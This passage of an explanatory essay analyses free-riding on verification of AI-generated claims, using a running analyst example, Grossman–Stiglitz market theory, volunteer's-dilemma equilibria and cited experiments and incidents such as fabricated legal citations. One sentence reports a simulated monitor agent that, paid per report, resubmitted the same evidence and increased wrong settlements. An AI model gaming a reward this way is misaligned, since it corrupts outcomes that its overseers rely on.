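# Free-Riding on Verification: How Much Checking of AI Claims Survives When Anyone Can Rely on Someone Else's

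## What does it mean to free-ride on someone else's check?

Free-riding on verification means relying on someone else's check of a claim without contributing to it. It is one case of the free rider problem, which economists and philosophers have long studied for goods such as national defence and clean air. Everyone benefits once such a good exists, so each person has a reason to let others provide it. The same is true of checked claims. AI makes the problem more pressing because a single system can give the same answer to thousands of people, any one of whom could check it for the rest.

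Suppose that 50 analysts at different firms ask the same AI system about the same supplier, and it tells all of them that the supplier has no overdue debts. The number of users, *N*, is 50 for now. The claim has a chance *e* = 10% of being wrong. An analyst who relies on it when it is wrong loses *L* = 100, and checking it costs *c* = 2, both in the same unit, such as dollars or hours. The unknown is *p*, the chance that a given user checks.

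This simplified case assumes that a check always finds the truth and that an analyst who learns the claim is wrong loses nothing beyond the 2. Real checks miss errors and raise false alarms, so *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) uses separate probabilities for catching an invalid claim, for flagging a valid one by mistake, and for successfully repairing or rejecting an invalid one. Leaving out these complications makes it easier to see the effect of the incentives alone.

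### What a check consists of

Checking, or verifying, a claim means putting in effort to find out whether it is true, beyond reading it and judging it plausible. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026), checking a scientific paper involves identifying its central claims, finding the evidence for each, recovering the assumptions (including unstated ones), and testing whether the evidence supports each claim.

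For the supplier, that means finding the filing or ledger that the claim supposedly rests on, working out what the claim assumes, such as its date and whether disputed invoices count, and then checking whether the source supports the claim under those assumptions. An analyst who stops after finding that a filing exists has done some work but can still pass on a false claim, because the filing might be two years old.

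The effort needed to check a claim depends heavily on the claim. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* contrasts false claims that are easy to catch, because they break arithmetic or contradict the evidence they cite, with others that take about as much expertise to catch as to answer correctly. The analysts' claim is easy to check, at a cost of 2 against a possible loss of 100.

"Checked" also covers very different amounts of work. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose a ladder for research papers that runs from a note on a paper's relevance, through a summary of its argument, up to independent replication and successful use in later work. The two lowest rungs involve no checking in the sense above. Checking starts with what they call a claim check, in which someone tests a single citation, figure, assumption or proof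 step. A claim check only justifies saying that someone has examined that one component. People who hear only that a colleague "checked the paper" may rely on that check for much more.

Why not just read the answer carefully and see whether it sounds right? Because the 10% in the example is the error rate among claims that already sound right. Ma's argument is that plausibility used to carry some information: a plausible paper took its author expertise and time, so the cost of writing one worked as a rough filter. AI has made plausible text cheap without making checks cheap to the same degree, and Zong and Zhang draw the same conclusion about polished prose, figures, equations and citations, which now tell a reader less about reliability than they did. People go on treating form as evidence all the same. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153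 Reddit accounts of people who got legal advice from AI. A minority compared several models or asked other Reddit users before acting. Most accounts contain no mention of checking, and Owens and colleagues attribute the advice's influence to its lawyer-like form and the reassurance it gave. (A post that leaves out a check is weak evidence that nobody made one.)

Doubting an answer doesn't replace checking it, since a user can distrust an answer, skip the check and rely on it anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) therefore treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate behaviours. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey in which 11% of those who answered an open question about checking wrote that they check when a result looks suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they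 already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit misses the errors that are hard to spot.

### Why the result is a public good

Economists usually define a public good by two features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates with examples. First, one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, as when Sally enjoys a symphony without diminishing Bob's enjoyment of it. Second, it is hard to exclude others. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it. The finding "this supplier does have overdue debts" clearly has the first feature, because forty-nine other analysts can use it after the one who discovered it without making it less useful to anyone.

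It is less clear whether a check has the second property, that others can't be kept from using it. The analyst who made the discovery can keep quiet. How easily an owner can exclude others depends on technology, law and custom, so the same good can be public in one setting and private in another. Zong and Zhang describe this problem in research: one reader checks a key lemma, another runs the code, a reading group finds an unfair comparison, and the findings stay in private notes and scattered posts, so later readers do the work again. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about firms, which repeat errors that another firm has already found when each treats its findings as a competitive asset. A finished check is therefore a public good only to the extent that others learn of it. The *sharing probability* measures this as the chance that one user's finding reaches the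 other users before they act.

The private value of a check is the loss the checker personally expects to avoid by making it. For one analyst, that is *eL* = 10% × 100 = 10, so a check that costs 2 leaves the analyst 8 better off. If the finding reaches all 50 analysts, its total value is *NeL* = 500, and the cost is still 2. A public good is worth producing when its users would together pay more for it than it costs, and this check is worth 250 times its cost. If all 50 analysts check separately, they avoid the same expected loss of 500 but spend 100, of which 98 goes to duplicate checks.

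So the checker gets 10 and the other analysts get 490. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, express this gap as an equation in which the social benefit of a little more checking equals the private benefit plus the gain to other people, and nobody compensates the checker for that gain. Others gain for a different reason in their model, where more checking makes the visible signs of quality more accurate for every consumer, including those who never hear what any particular check found.

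The sum of 500 also assumes that information doesn't lose value to one analyst when another learns it. This is true when the information helps them avoid a bad supplier, but not when a trader profits from knowing something before the market does. That is why economists have found it puzzling that anyone pays for information that others can then learn from prices.

### Equilibrium

The models predict how much checking will remain by working out where people's choices settle. An *equilibrium* is a state in which nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally would each give up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays for all of it, he is 50 down and Sally is 100 up. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money, and the same goes for her, so neither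 pays and there is no station. This is the equilibrium, even though both would prefer that they both pay.

The analysts are in a different position from Bob, who would never buy the station by himself. An analyst who was sure that nobody else would check should spend the 2 to avoid an expected loss of 10, but one who was sure that a colleague would check and pass on the result should save the 2. Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a similar case, in which a person may be tempted to dodge paying for a police force that millions of others support, yet find it worthwhile to join a local patrol if there are no police at all. A situation in which one person's costly act is enough for all, and each hopes that another will do it, is usually called a *volunteer's dilemma*.

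With interests like these, the resting point may be one in which people act with certain probabilities instead of always or never. Game theorists call this a *mixed* equilibrium. We need the symbol *p* because an analyst might check some claims and not others, even when the claims look alike.

### Three reasons for leaving a claim unchecked

Someone who uses an AI system's answer without checking it may be correctly relying on another person's check. This is free-riding in the strict sense, and it can be sound for the individual. List and Pettit (2003), in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, analyse it for a group that votes on a question of fact, where each member is somewhat more likely than not to judge correctly. A member who sets aside a private judgement and votes with the majority is more likely to be right than one who votes independently, but that vote adds no evidence. If eight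 of nine members vote one way and one of the eight was copying, the majority contains only seven independent judgements, and the group will overrate its verdict unless it knows about the copying. If one analyst checks the supplier and 49 accept the result, 50 people believe the claim but only one has checked it. List and Pettit add that the temptation to free-ride depends on what a member believes about the others. A member who comes to think that everyone else is copying too no longer has a reason to follow them.

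People can also believe that somebody has checked when nobody has. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed a summer section with an AI-generated reading list, and more than half of the books on it did not exist (Fortune, 2025). The section came from King Features, a syndicator owned by the publisher Hearst. Victor Lim, an executive at the owner of the *Sun-Times*, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody there had reviewed the section because it came from a newspaper publisher, and "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this".

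Polished writing makes it easier to believe, wrongly, that someone has already checked a claim. In the workplace survey reported in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) said AI moved work downstream rather than removing it. One complained of polished drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". A label saying that the text comes from AI and needs verifying corrects the false belief but still leaves the checking to the recipient, and a few respondents resented the label for that reason.

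In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at a second law firm, who built it into the brief without knowing or asking where the research came from. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. The special master, a retired judge appointed by the court, could not confirm two of the citations and wrote to the lawyers. They deleted those two and sent the brief back with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. They had relied on his check, which covered only two citations, and had not checked the rest themselves. He struck the briefs and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. This is probably a case of mistaken trust, but his order does not establish what the second firm assumed about the first.

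Finally, a check may not be worth making for a user even if that user is the only one who could make it. If the error rate in the running example falls from 10% to 1%, the private value of a check falls to 1, which is less than the 2 it costs. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents reason this way. They use AI for entertainment or for nothing important, or, as one put it, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". No one is free-riding in this case, because there is no check to rely on. There may still be a free rider problem, which Cullity separates from free-riding because it can exist when no one free-rides. At a 1% error rate, a shared check would be worth 50 to the 50 analysts together, far more than 2, but none of them has a reason to make it.

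These people all look the same from outside, but one way to distinguish them is to imagine telling each one that nobody else has checked or will check. At a 10% error rate, an analyst who was counting on a colleague, rightly or wrongly, now has a reason to spend the 2 on checking. At a 1% error rate, the analyst still has no reason to check.

### What "collapse" can mean

People who warn that verification will collapse conflate three quantities that can change separately. The first is each person's rate of checking, *p*. The second is the chance that at least one person checks, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* if *N* users decide independently. The third is the *residual error*, the share of claims that are still wrong after any checking, when people rely on them.

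Suppose that all 50 analysts used to check and that each now does so only one time in ten. Individual checking has fallen by 90%, but the chance that at least one analyst checks is still 99.5%. The residual error then depends almost entirely on the sharing probability. If every finding reaches everybody in time, the analysts rely on a wrong claim about once in 2,000 cases. If no finding reaches anybody else, each analyst does so in 9% of cases, compared with 10% if nobody checked. With five analysts instead of 50, the same rate of checking gives only a 41% chance that anyone checks, and a residual error of about 6% even with perfect sharing.

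Residual error also depends on the source's error rate. If the AI system improves until only 1% of its claims are wrong and every analyst then stops checking, both measures of checking fall to zero, but the residual error is 1%, compared with 9% when one in ten analysts checked and kept the result private.

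## Why would anyone pay to check if the answer becomes free to all?

In a financial market, the result of a check can leak out without anyone deciding to share it. A trader who pays to learn that a company is worth more than its share price will buy the shares. The buying pushes the price up, and everyone who sees the new price learns part of what the trader paid to find out. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) worked out how much costly research survives this leak. They found that some does, as long as the price never reveals everything the researchers learned.

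### How the price gives a finding away

In their model, people divide their money between a safe asset and a risky share. The share's return is the sum of two parts. Anyone can pay a cost *c* to learn one part, called the signal here, in advance, but nobody can learn the other. The traders all start out alike and differ only in whether they have paid.

Those who have paid buy more shares when the signal is good and fewer when it is bad, so the price rises and falls with the signal. Those who haven't paid know this, and over many rounds they have seen which prices went with which returns, so they can use the current price to estimate the return. Their estimates are imperfect because the number of shares on offer also varies at random and they can't observe it. A high price may mean good news or just a shortage of shares. Economists call this random variation *noise*.

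Each trader can therefore pay *c* for the signal or look at the price for free. Paying is worth less as more traders do it, because their trades make the price a better guide for everyone else and because each has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. The market is in equilibrium when traders do equally well whether or not they pay.

Suppose now that there is no noise. The price moves only with the signal, so anyone can work out the signal from it. Each trader who paid is one of a great many and assumes that the price would be just as informative without their own trades, so each would do better to save the cost. But if they all stop paying, the price contains no information, and a trader who buys the signal has an advantage over the whole market. If the cost is low enough, someone will buy it. Then the price reveals the signal again, and the buyers again wish they had saved their money.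 The model has no equilibrium in this case. (If the signal costs more than it is worth even to its only owner, nobody pays, and that is stable.)

This is the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. Financial economists had argued that "prices fully reflect all available information" and had noted that free information would be sufficient for this. Grossman and Stiglitz replied that free information is also necessary.

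### How much stays hidden

To calculate the hidden part, Grossman and Stiglitz assume that the signal, the noise and the unknowable part of the return all follow bell curves. They also assume *constant absolute risk aversion*, which means that the amount of risk people take doesn't depend on how rich they are. The symbol *a* measures how strongly they dislike risk. If the safe asset pays no interest, paying and not paying are equally good when

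(variance of the return for someone who sees only the price) ÷ (variance for someone who has the signal) = exp(2*ac*).

The left side measures how much more uncertain non-payers are than payers. The signal's cost and people's dislike of risk determine how large that gap must be for the signal to be worth buying, and people keep buying until the gap shrinks to that size.

Let *n* be the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the part that nobody can learn (it has nothing to do with *N*, the number of users). Let *h* be the share of the signal that the price fails to reveal, which is one minus the squared correlation between the two. The left side then equals 1 + *nh*, and so

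*h* = (exp(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*.

With *a* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *n* = 1, exp(0.2) is about 1.22, so the price leaves about 22% of the signal hidden. Someone who sees only the price faces 22% more variance than someone who paid. If nobody had paid, everyone would face twice the variance of an informed trader. Halving the cost to 0.05 cuts the hidden share to 10.5%. At a cost of about 0.35, the hidden share reaches 100% because nobody finds the signal worth buying. The formula applies only when some traders pay and others don't.

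Surprisingly, the formula has no term for noise. More noise makes the price harder to interpret, but it also makes the signal more attractive. More traders then buy the signal, and their trades move the price more. Grossman and Stiglitz prove that the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose both parts of the return have a variance of 1. If the supply of shares per trader has a standard deviation of 0.2, 37.5% of traders pay for the signal. If it is 0.4, 75% pay. The price hides 22% of the signal in both cases. Above a standard deviation of about 0.53, everyone is already paying, so further noise does make the price less informative.

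When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, fewer than 2% of traders pay, and the price still reveals 78% of the signal. Describing this as a "collapse" in checking would hide the fact that the information everyone relies on is as good as before, even though almost nobody checks. However, as noise shrinks, traders' beliefs become nearly identical and they have less reason to trade, so Grossman and Stiglitz expect markets with very informative prices to be thin.

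### Does the paradox need noise?

Noise is an awkward basis for a theory because it stands for trading that the model does not explain. In a preliminary draft, *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, Breugem (2026) argues that constant absolute risk aversion creates the problem that noise is then needed to solve.

In his model, several groups of traders each get their own clue about whether an asset will pay 1 or 0. If traders have constant absolute risk aversion, the market price averages the groups' log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that the asset pays divided by the chance that it doesn't). Independent clues are combined by adding their log-odds, so anyone can recover the combined evidence from the price. Other preferences give a different average. If traders value money logarithmically, so that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them,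 the price is the wealth-weighted average of the groups' probabilities.

Suppose three equally rich groups start from even odds. In the first situation, one group's clue puts the chance at 80% and the other two groups learn nothing and stay at 50%, so all the evidence together puts it at 80%. In the second, each group's clue puts the chance at 60%, and the three clues together put it at 77%. With logarithmic preferences, the price is 0.60 in both situations, so nobody can tell from it which one they are in. With constant absolute risk aversion, the prices would be 0.61 and 0.60, and a careful reader could tell the situations apart.

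This example assumes that traders use only their own clues. Breugem proves that the price then doesn't reveal all the information under any preference in the standard family he studies except constant absolute risk aversion. For traders who also learn from the price, he solves a model with three groups numerically and finds that some information remains hidden and a private clue still has positive value. If he is right, there is a reason to pay for information even in a market without noise. His result still supports the main conclusion of Grossman and Stiglitz, because research is profitable only if the price leaves something hidden. Traders will also buy a clue only if it is worth more than it costs.

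### Do people pay in the laboratory?

In *Market for Information*, Sunder (1992) ran experimental markets in which participants could buy information about an asset's uncertain dividend before trading the asset. When he auctioned the information to a fixed number of highest bidders, its price fell close to zero. When he instead set a fairly high price and let people choose, the number of buyers moved towards the level at which they earned back what they had paid. Both results fit the theory. The auction fixed the number of informed traders, so only the price of information could adjust. Even when that price was near zero, the winning bidders were informed, and the other traders could learn what they knew from the asset's price.

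The information in Sunder's auctions was perfect. Grossman and Stiglitz show that in this case there is no equilibrium even with noise, because a trader who faces no risk trades so heavily that others can infer the signal from the price. *Costly Information Acquisition, Social Networks and Asset Prices* (Halim, Riyanto and Roy, 2017) cites an earlier experiment in which traders did value imperfect information, and traders in its own experiment did too.

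They put 192 students in Singapore into markets of eight. In each of twelve rounds, a computer secretly chose one of two urns. An asset paid 10 units if it was urn A, which held six black balls and four white ones, and nothing if it was urn B, which held four black and six white. Everyone saw two draws from the urn for free, could buy up to five more at 3 units each, and then traded for three minutes. In the version where purchases stayed private, 58% of decisions were to buy at least one draw, and the average was 1.62 draws. (People bought less in versions where others could see the draws they had paid for.)

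The average participant in the private version lost 4.85 units a round, almost exactly the cost of 1.62 draws. This had to happen because trading only moves money between the eight people in a market, while research takes money out. The average doesn't show whether the buyers did worse than the others.

Two other experiments do compare buyers with non-buyers, and the buyers did worse after costs. Huber, Angerer and Kirchler (2010), in *Experimental asset markets with endogenous choice of costly asymmetric information*, offered five levels of information, four of which cost money. Participants who bought nothing earned the most after costs. Those with a moderate amount of information did worst even before costs, and over time people learned to buy either everything or nothing. Market efficiency fell as information became more expensive, as the formula predicts. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues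 (2018), in *Information (non)aggregation in markets with costly signal acquisition*, varied the cost across six treatments and found that information improved people's trading, but by less than it cost them. Market prices also failed to reflect the combined information that participants had bought.

Buyers of information broke even when trades were less visible. In the experiment reported in *Costly Information Acquisition in Decentralized Markets* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and Yang, 2017), 14 to 18 people in each of five sessions traded in pairs, and nobody else could see a pair's offers. In one session, four people received a signal for free and the other twelve bid for three more. Bidders stayed willing to pay throughout. Those who won a signal earned more than the others before subtracting its price and about the same afterward, and this equality defines equilibrium in Grossman and Stiglitz's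 model. People without a signal also bid more when few others had one. We would expect this if informed traders make each other's information less valuable, but the theory of paired trading that the experiment tested predicted the opposite.

People didn't stop buying information altogether in any of these experiments. If anything they bought too much, and the losses that Huber and colleagues and Corgnet and colleagues found suggest that people buy some of the research in these markets by mistake. Participants have only a few hours to notice that buying doesn't pay, while a professional trader who loses money on research every year has more time to notice, as does the trader's employer.

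### Have language models made prices harder to beat?

Language models have cut the cost of reading the news about a company and judging what it means for the stock. According to the formula, a lower *c* should shrink the hidden share without removing it. Profits from reading the news should therefore fall as traders adopt the models, but some should remain as long as reading costs anything.

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked ChatGPT to rate headlines about 4,123 US companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price, and tested a strategy of buying the companies with good news and betting against those with bad news. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much its returns vary, was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months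 of 2024. A study described in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) reports that the Sharpe ratio of another news-based strategy, measured over rolling five-year periods, fell from a peak near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018. The study attributes the fall to asset managers' use of language models.

Lopez-Lira and Tang call their evidence suggestive, but the timing is a reason to be more cautious. More than half of the fall came between late 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, so its wider use can't explain much of that part. Trading strategies also tend to earn less after their discoverers publish them, whatever technology they use.

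Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*. They fixed their hypotheses in advance, removed company names from the news, and kept the 2026 share prices sealed until the analysis plan was final. For large US companies from January to July 2026, the commercial models' readings of the morning's news had a daily correlation of about 0.075 with the price change between the previous close and the market's opening, and about zero with price changes after the opening. The opening price already reflected the news by the time a reader could buy at it, and none of the planned strategies made money after trading costs. The models could often guess which company a story was about even without the names, which should have helped them if they remembered what happened next.

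That study covers a single period, so it can't show that AI made prices react faster. It also covers only the S&P 500, while Lopez-Lira and Tang found the strongest effects in small companies. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) uses language models to turn Dow Jones headlines into lists of numbers. It finds that forecasts built on these numbers predicted the next day's returns over 2004–2025, mostly because the headlines reveal the type of event, such as an analyst's downgrade. The paper cautions that lasting predictability doesn't prove that prices absorb news slowly. The text may identify companies whose shares earn more for lasting reasons, and a model may have memorised during training what happened to a company.

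Market prices don't seem to fully reflect public information either. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, treat twelve OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025 as summaries of the public text available at different dates. The information they extract from the models is associated with companies' later results and returns, beyond what standard valuation measures capture. This makes sense if *c* includes the effort of digesting public text, since a document that is free to download can still take work to understand.

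All this fits a market in which reading has become easier and the reward for it has shrunk as a result but not disappeared. It doesn't establish how much of the reduction is due to language models.

### What plays the part of the price for an AI answer?

Suppose one of the 50 analysts discovers that the supplier does have overdue debts. A trader who made such a discovery would act on it, and the share price would move to reflect some of that research. The AI system's answer stays the same unless somebody reports the error and the operator corrects it, so the next analyst who asks may well get the same false claim.

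The nearest thing to a price is therefore whatever carries a finding from one user to the next, such as a message to colleagues or a public correction. The sharing probability measures how well this works. Traders reveal what they know by trading on it, whether or not they want to, while AI users reveal nothing by default. So in many settings the analysts can't free-ride even if they want to.

Uninformed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model also know how far to trust the price, because they have seen many prices and outcomes. People who read AI answers seldom have that kind of record. The *Chicago Sun-Times* trusted a section from a syndicator because it assumed an editor had checked it. Traders in the model don't make this sort of mistake, since they discount the price by exactly the right amount.

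The price of the answer could also pay for checking. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models AI agents that buy answers from language models and resell them. An agent can make a costly check that its customers don't see. If an answer turns out to be made up, the relationship ends and the agent loses future income, so it has a reason to keep checking. Both the amount of checking and the price rise with the share of customers who care a great deal about accuracy, as in law or medicine. This moves the work from the user to the seller, but it still depends on someone finding the errors.

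Comparing answers from several AI systems doesn't do what a market does either. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that pooling forecasts only combines existing information, while a market gives people a reason to find new information. But it matters what the reward is for. In their simulation of a prediction market, paying a monitor for each report led it to submit the same evidence repeatedly, and the average number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per run.

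The largest difference is in what the checker gains. A trader profits from knowing something that others don't, so a more widely shared mistake is a bigger opportunity. This can reward the wrong research. Chen and colleagues cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that trading early on news that will come out anyway is profitable for the trader and nearly useless to society. An analyst who checks the supplier, by contrast, only avoids a personal loss. The check is worth 10 to that analyst whether 50 people or 50,000 believe the false claim, so the reward doesn't grow with the damage the claim could do.

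The same difference makes the paradox less severe for AI answers. When every finding reaches all participants at once, Grossman and Stiglitz's market has no equilibrium, but the 50 analysts still have one, in which one analyst checks and the other 49 rely on the result. The check is still worth making for the analyst who does it, although each would prefer that someone else did it.

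## How much checking is left when any one of many users could do it?

No one has decided which of the 50 analysts should check the supplier for the rest. This is the volunteer's dilemma, named after the sociologist Andreas Diekmann's paper *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Diekmann concluded that the question of how to play rationally has a definite answer only if the players can talk freely and so agree on a volunteer. The analysts work at different firms and have no way to agree, so each has to guess what the others will do.

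### One check is enough

Suppose that every finding reaches all the analysts before they act and that each analyst checks with the same probability *p*. An analyst who checks pays 2. An analyst who doesn't check loses nothing if somebody else checks, and 10 on average if nobody does. The chance that none of the other *N* − 1 analysts checks is (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). In a mixed equilibrium, checking and not checking must cost the same, because otherwise everyone would switch to the cheaper option. So

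(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) × *eL* = *c*, which gives *p* = 1 − (*c*/*eL*)^(1/(*N* − 1)).

In the example, *c*/*eL* is 0.2, so the chance that none of an analyst's colleagues checks must be 20%, whatever the size of the group. If that chance were lower, no analyst would have a reason to check, and if it were higher, they all would. In a group of two, each analyst must therefore check 80% of the time, while in a group of 100, each checks only about 1.6% of the time.

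The chance that nobody in the group checks is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which equals (*c*/*eL*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)). Multiplying it by the 10% error rate gives the residual error.

| Users (*N*) | Chance that a given user checks | Expected number of checkers | Chance that nobody checks | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.04 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.64 | 0.17 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 0.032 | 1.62 | 0.19 | 1.9% |
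| 100 | 0.016 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 2.0% |

As the group grows, each user's rate of checking falls towards zero, but the expected number of checkers hardly changes. It settles near ln(*eL*/*c*), which is ln 5, or about 1.61. A group of 100 therefore does about as much checking as a group of two. The larger group is more likely to leave a claim unchecked because the number of checkers varies more from claim to claim. Two analysts who each check 80% of the time seldom both skip the same claim, while 100 analysts who each check 1.6% of the time all skip about one claim in five.

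*Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) traces this worry to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that larger groups are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of a collective good. In Diekmann's game, the chance that nobody acts does rise with the size of the group, but it never exceeds *c*/*eL*, which is 20% here.

The equilibrium is still bad for the analysts. An analyst who checks loses 2, and one who doesn't check expects to lose the same amount, so each analyst's expected loss is 2 in a group of any size. Fifty analysts expect to lose 100 in total, about 3 from checking and 97 from wrong claims that nobody caught. They would lose the same total if they all checked privately and shared nothing. If one analyst checked and shared the result, the group would lose only 2. Diekmann noted more generally that the mixed strategy earns a player no more than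 the safest strategy does.

### Why a more accurate model can leave the same errors

In a large group, the chance that nobody checks is close to *c*/*eL*. The residual error is the error rate *e* times that chance, so *e* cancels out and leaves about *c*/*L*, the cost of a check divided by the loss from relying on a wrong claim. In the example, this is 2%.

Suppose the AI system improves and its error rate falls from 10% to 3%. The private value of a check falls from 10 to 3, and the analysts check less until the chance that nobody checks has risen from 20% to about 67%. The residual error is two thirds of 3%, which is again 2%, so each analyst still expects to lose 2. If the error rate falls to 1.5%, a check is worth only 1.5 to the person who makes it, so nobody checks and the residual error is 1.5%. Members of a large group therefore gain nothing as the error rate falls from 10% to 2%,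 and benefit only from improvements beyond that.

In a small group, the more accurate system can leave more errors. When two analysts use a system that is wrong 10% of the time, each checks 80% of claims, and they rely on a wrong claim in 0.4% of cases. With a system that is wrong 3% of the time, each checks a third of claims, and they rely on a wrong one in 1.3% of cases. The effort they save on checking just makes up for the extra mistakes.

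The residual error in a large group does depend on *c* and *L*. If a better search tool halves the cost of a check to 1, the residual error falls to 1%, provided the producer of the claims doesn't change its behaviour in response. If each analyst would lose 1,000 instead of 100 from a wrong claim, the residual error falls to 0.2%.

These results assume that all users have the same stakes and costs, and that every user knows *N*. Unequal stakes can change who checks, and someone who asks an AI system a question usually has no idea how many others have received the same answer. If 100 analysts each believe that there are only ten of them, each checks 16% of the time and somebody almost certainly catches the error. If ten analysts believe that there are 100, each checks 1.6% of the time, the chance that nobody checks is 85%, and the residual error is 8.5%. Overestimating how many people share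 an answer seems the easier mistake to make with a popular chatbot, since its users know that millions of people use it, while very few of them may have asked about this supplier.

### When only some findings get through

The calculation so far assumes that every finding reaches everybody. Let *s* be the probability that a finding reaches a given colleague. An analyst who doesn't check then escapes a loss only if a colleague checks and the finding reaches the analyst, so *sp* replaces *p* in the equilibrium condition. For 50 analysts, *sp* must equal 0.032. With perfect sharing, each analyst checks 3.2% of the time, as before. If only one finding in ten reaches a given colleague, each analyst checks 32% of the time. If fewer than about one in 31 does, everybody checks.

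Analysts who check for themselves don't depend on their colleagues, which reduces the residual error. The residual error is 1.9% with perfect sharing, 1.35% when one finding in ten gets through, and zero when so few get through that everybody checks. Better sharing therefore increases the number of errors people rely on, but it leaves analysts no better or worse off, because the expected loss is 2 per analyst in all three cases.

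Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, find that sharing does help once the cost of a check varies from one person to the next. In their model an audience hears a public message and each member decides whether to accept what it recommends. Each member can first pay to find out the truth. These costs are private, and they range evenly from zero up to some maximum. Everybody decides at the same moment whether to check, and each finding then reaches the whole audience with a fixed probability. Let *a* be the chance that a member would check if nobody shared anything. With sharing, the chance falls to the value that solves

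*p* = *a*(1 − *sp*)^(*N* − 1).

For two users and perfect sharing this gives *p* = *a*/(1 + *a*).

Suppose the check is worth 10 to each of two analysts, as before, and each analyst's cost of checking is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12.5. Without sharing, an analyst checks if the cost is below 10, so each learns the truth with probability *a* = 0.8. With perfect sharing, each checks with probability 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 and learns the truth if either of them checks, which has probability 1 − 0.56² = 0.69. The residual error rises from 2% to 3.1%.

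Even so, the average analyst's total loss falls from 6.0 to 4.3. Losses from wrong claims rise from 2.0 to 3.1, but spending on checks falls from 4.0 to 1.2. An analyst whose check would cost 12 never checks, and without sharing loses 10 on average. With sharing, the other analyst catches the error 44% of the time, which reduces the expected loss to 5.6. An analyst who can check for 1 pays 1 in both cases. No analyst is worse off, because each bears the smaller of the cost of checking and the expected loss from not checking, and sharing can only reduce the second amount.

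The effect of sharing on knowledge depends on how much people would have checked by themselves. In the two-user case, Lukyanov and Safaryan show that perfect sharing lowers the chance of learning the truth when *a* is above about 0.62 and raises it when *a* is lower. If *a* is 0.3, the chance rises from 0.30 to 0.41. Sharing mainly replaces checks when most people would have checked anyway, but when few would have, it mainly gives people findings they would have missed.

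Their welfare result counts only the losses of the people in the audience. If the analysts' mistakes also hurt others, such as employees of a firm that depends on a failing supplier, those people would prefer the arrangement without sharing, in which the analysts know more. The result also assumes a finding reaches others automatically, but an AI user's finding does not.

### Why the cheapest check matters

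If checking has a fixed cost of 2, the residual error rises with the size of the group and levels off at 2%. If costs range down to zero, the error falls as the group grows. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that if each finding has a fixed chance of reaching everybody, the probability that a member learns the truth approaches 1 and the average loss approaches zero as the audience grows.

In the running example, with costs between 0 and 12.5 and perfect sharing, their equation gives a residual error of 1.7% for ten analysts, 0.4% for 100 and 0.06% for 1,000. The expected number of checkers rises slowly, from 1.6 to 3.2 to 5.1. As the group grows, each analyst becomes more confident that somebody else will check, and so checks only if their own cost is very low. But a larger group also contains more people with very low costs. Among 1,000 analysts, only those with costs below 0.063 check, which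 is about five people.

This stops working if checking has a minimum cost. Suppose the residual error among many analysts were only 0.3%. The chance that nobody else checks would then be about 3%, and a check would be worth 3% of 10, or 0.3. If the cheapest check costs 2, nobody would make it, so the error could not stay at 0.3%. Adding users can therefore lower the residual error only to the cheapest user's cost of checking divided by *L*.

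For many claims, some user will be able to check with very little effort. A bank that the supplier owes money to doesn't need to look anything up. But its employee still has to notice the false answer and report it, and the other users have to find the report and decide whether to believe it. The effort that sets the floor includes reporting, which may take longer than checking when the checker already knows the truth.

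Lukyanov and Safaryan note that the result could also change if each person can reach only a limited number of contacts, or if a finding is less likely to get through as the audience grows. Both seem likely in an online forum with a million members, since no member can read more than a fraction of the posts.

### Who checks in a network

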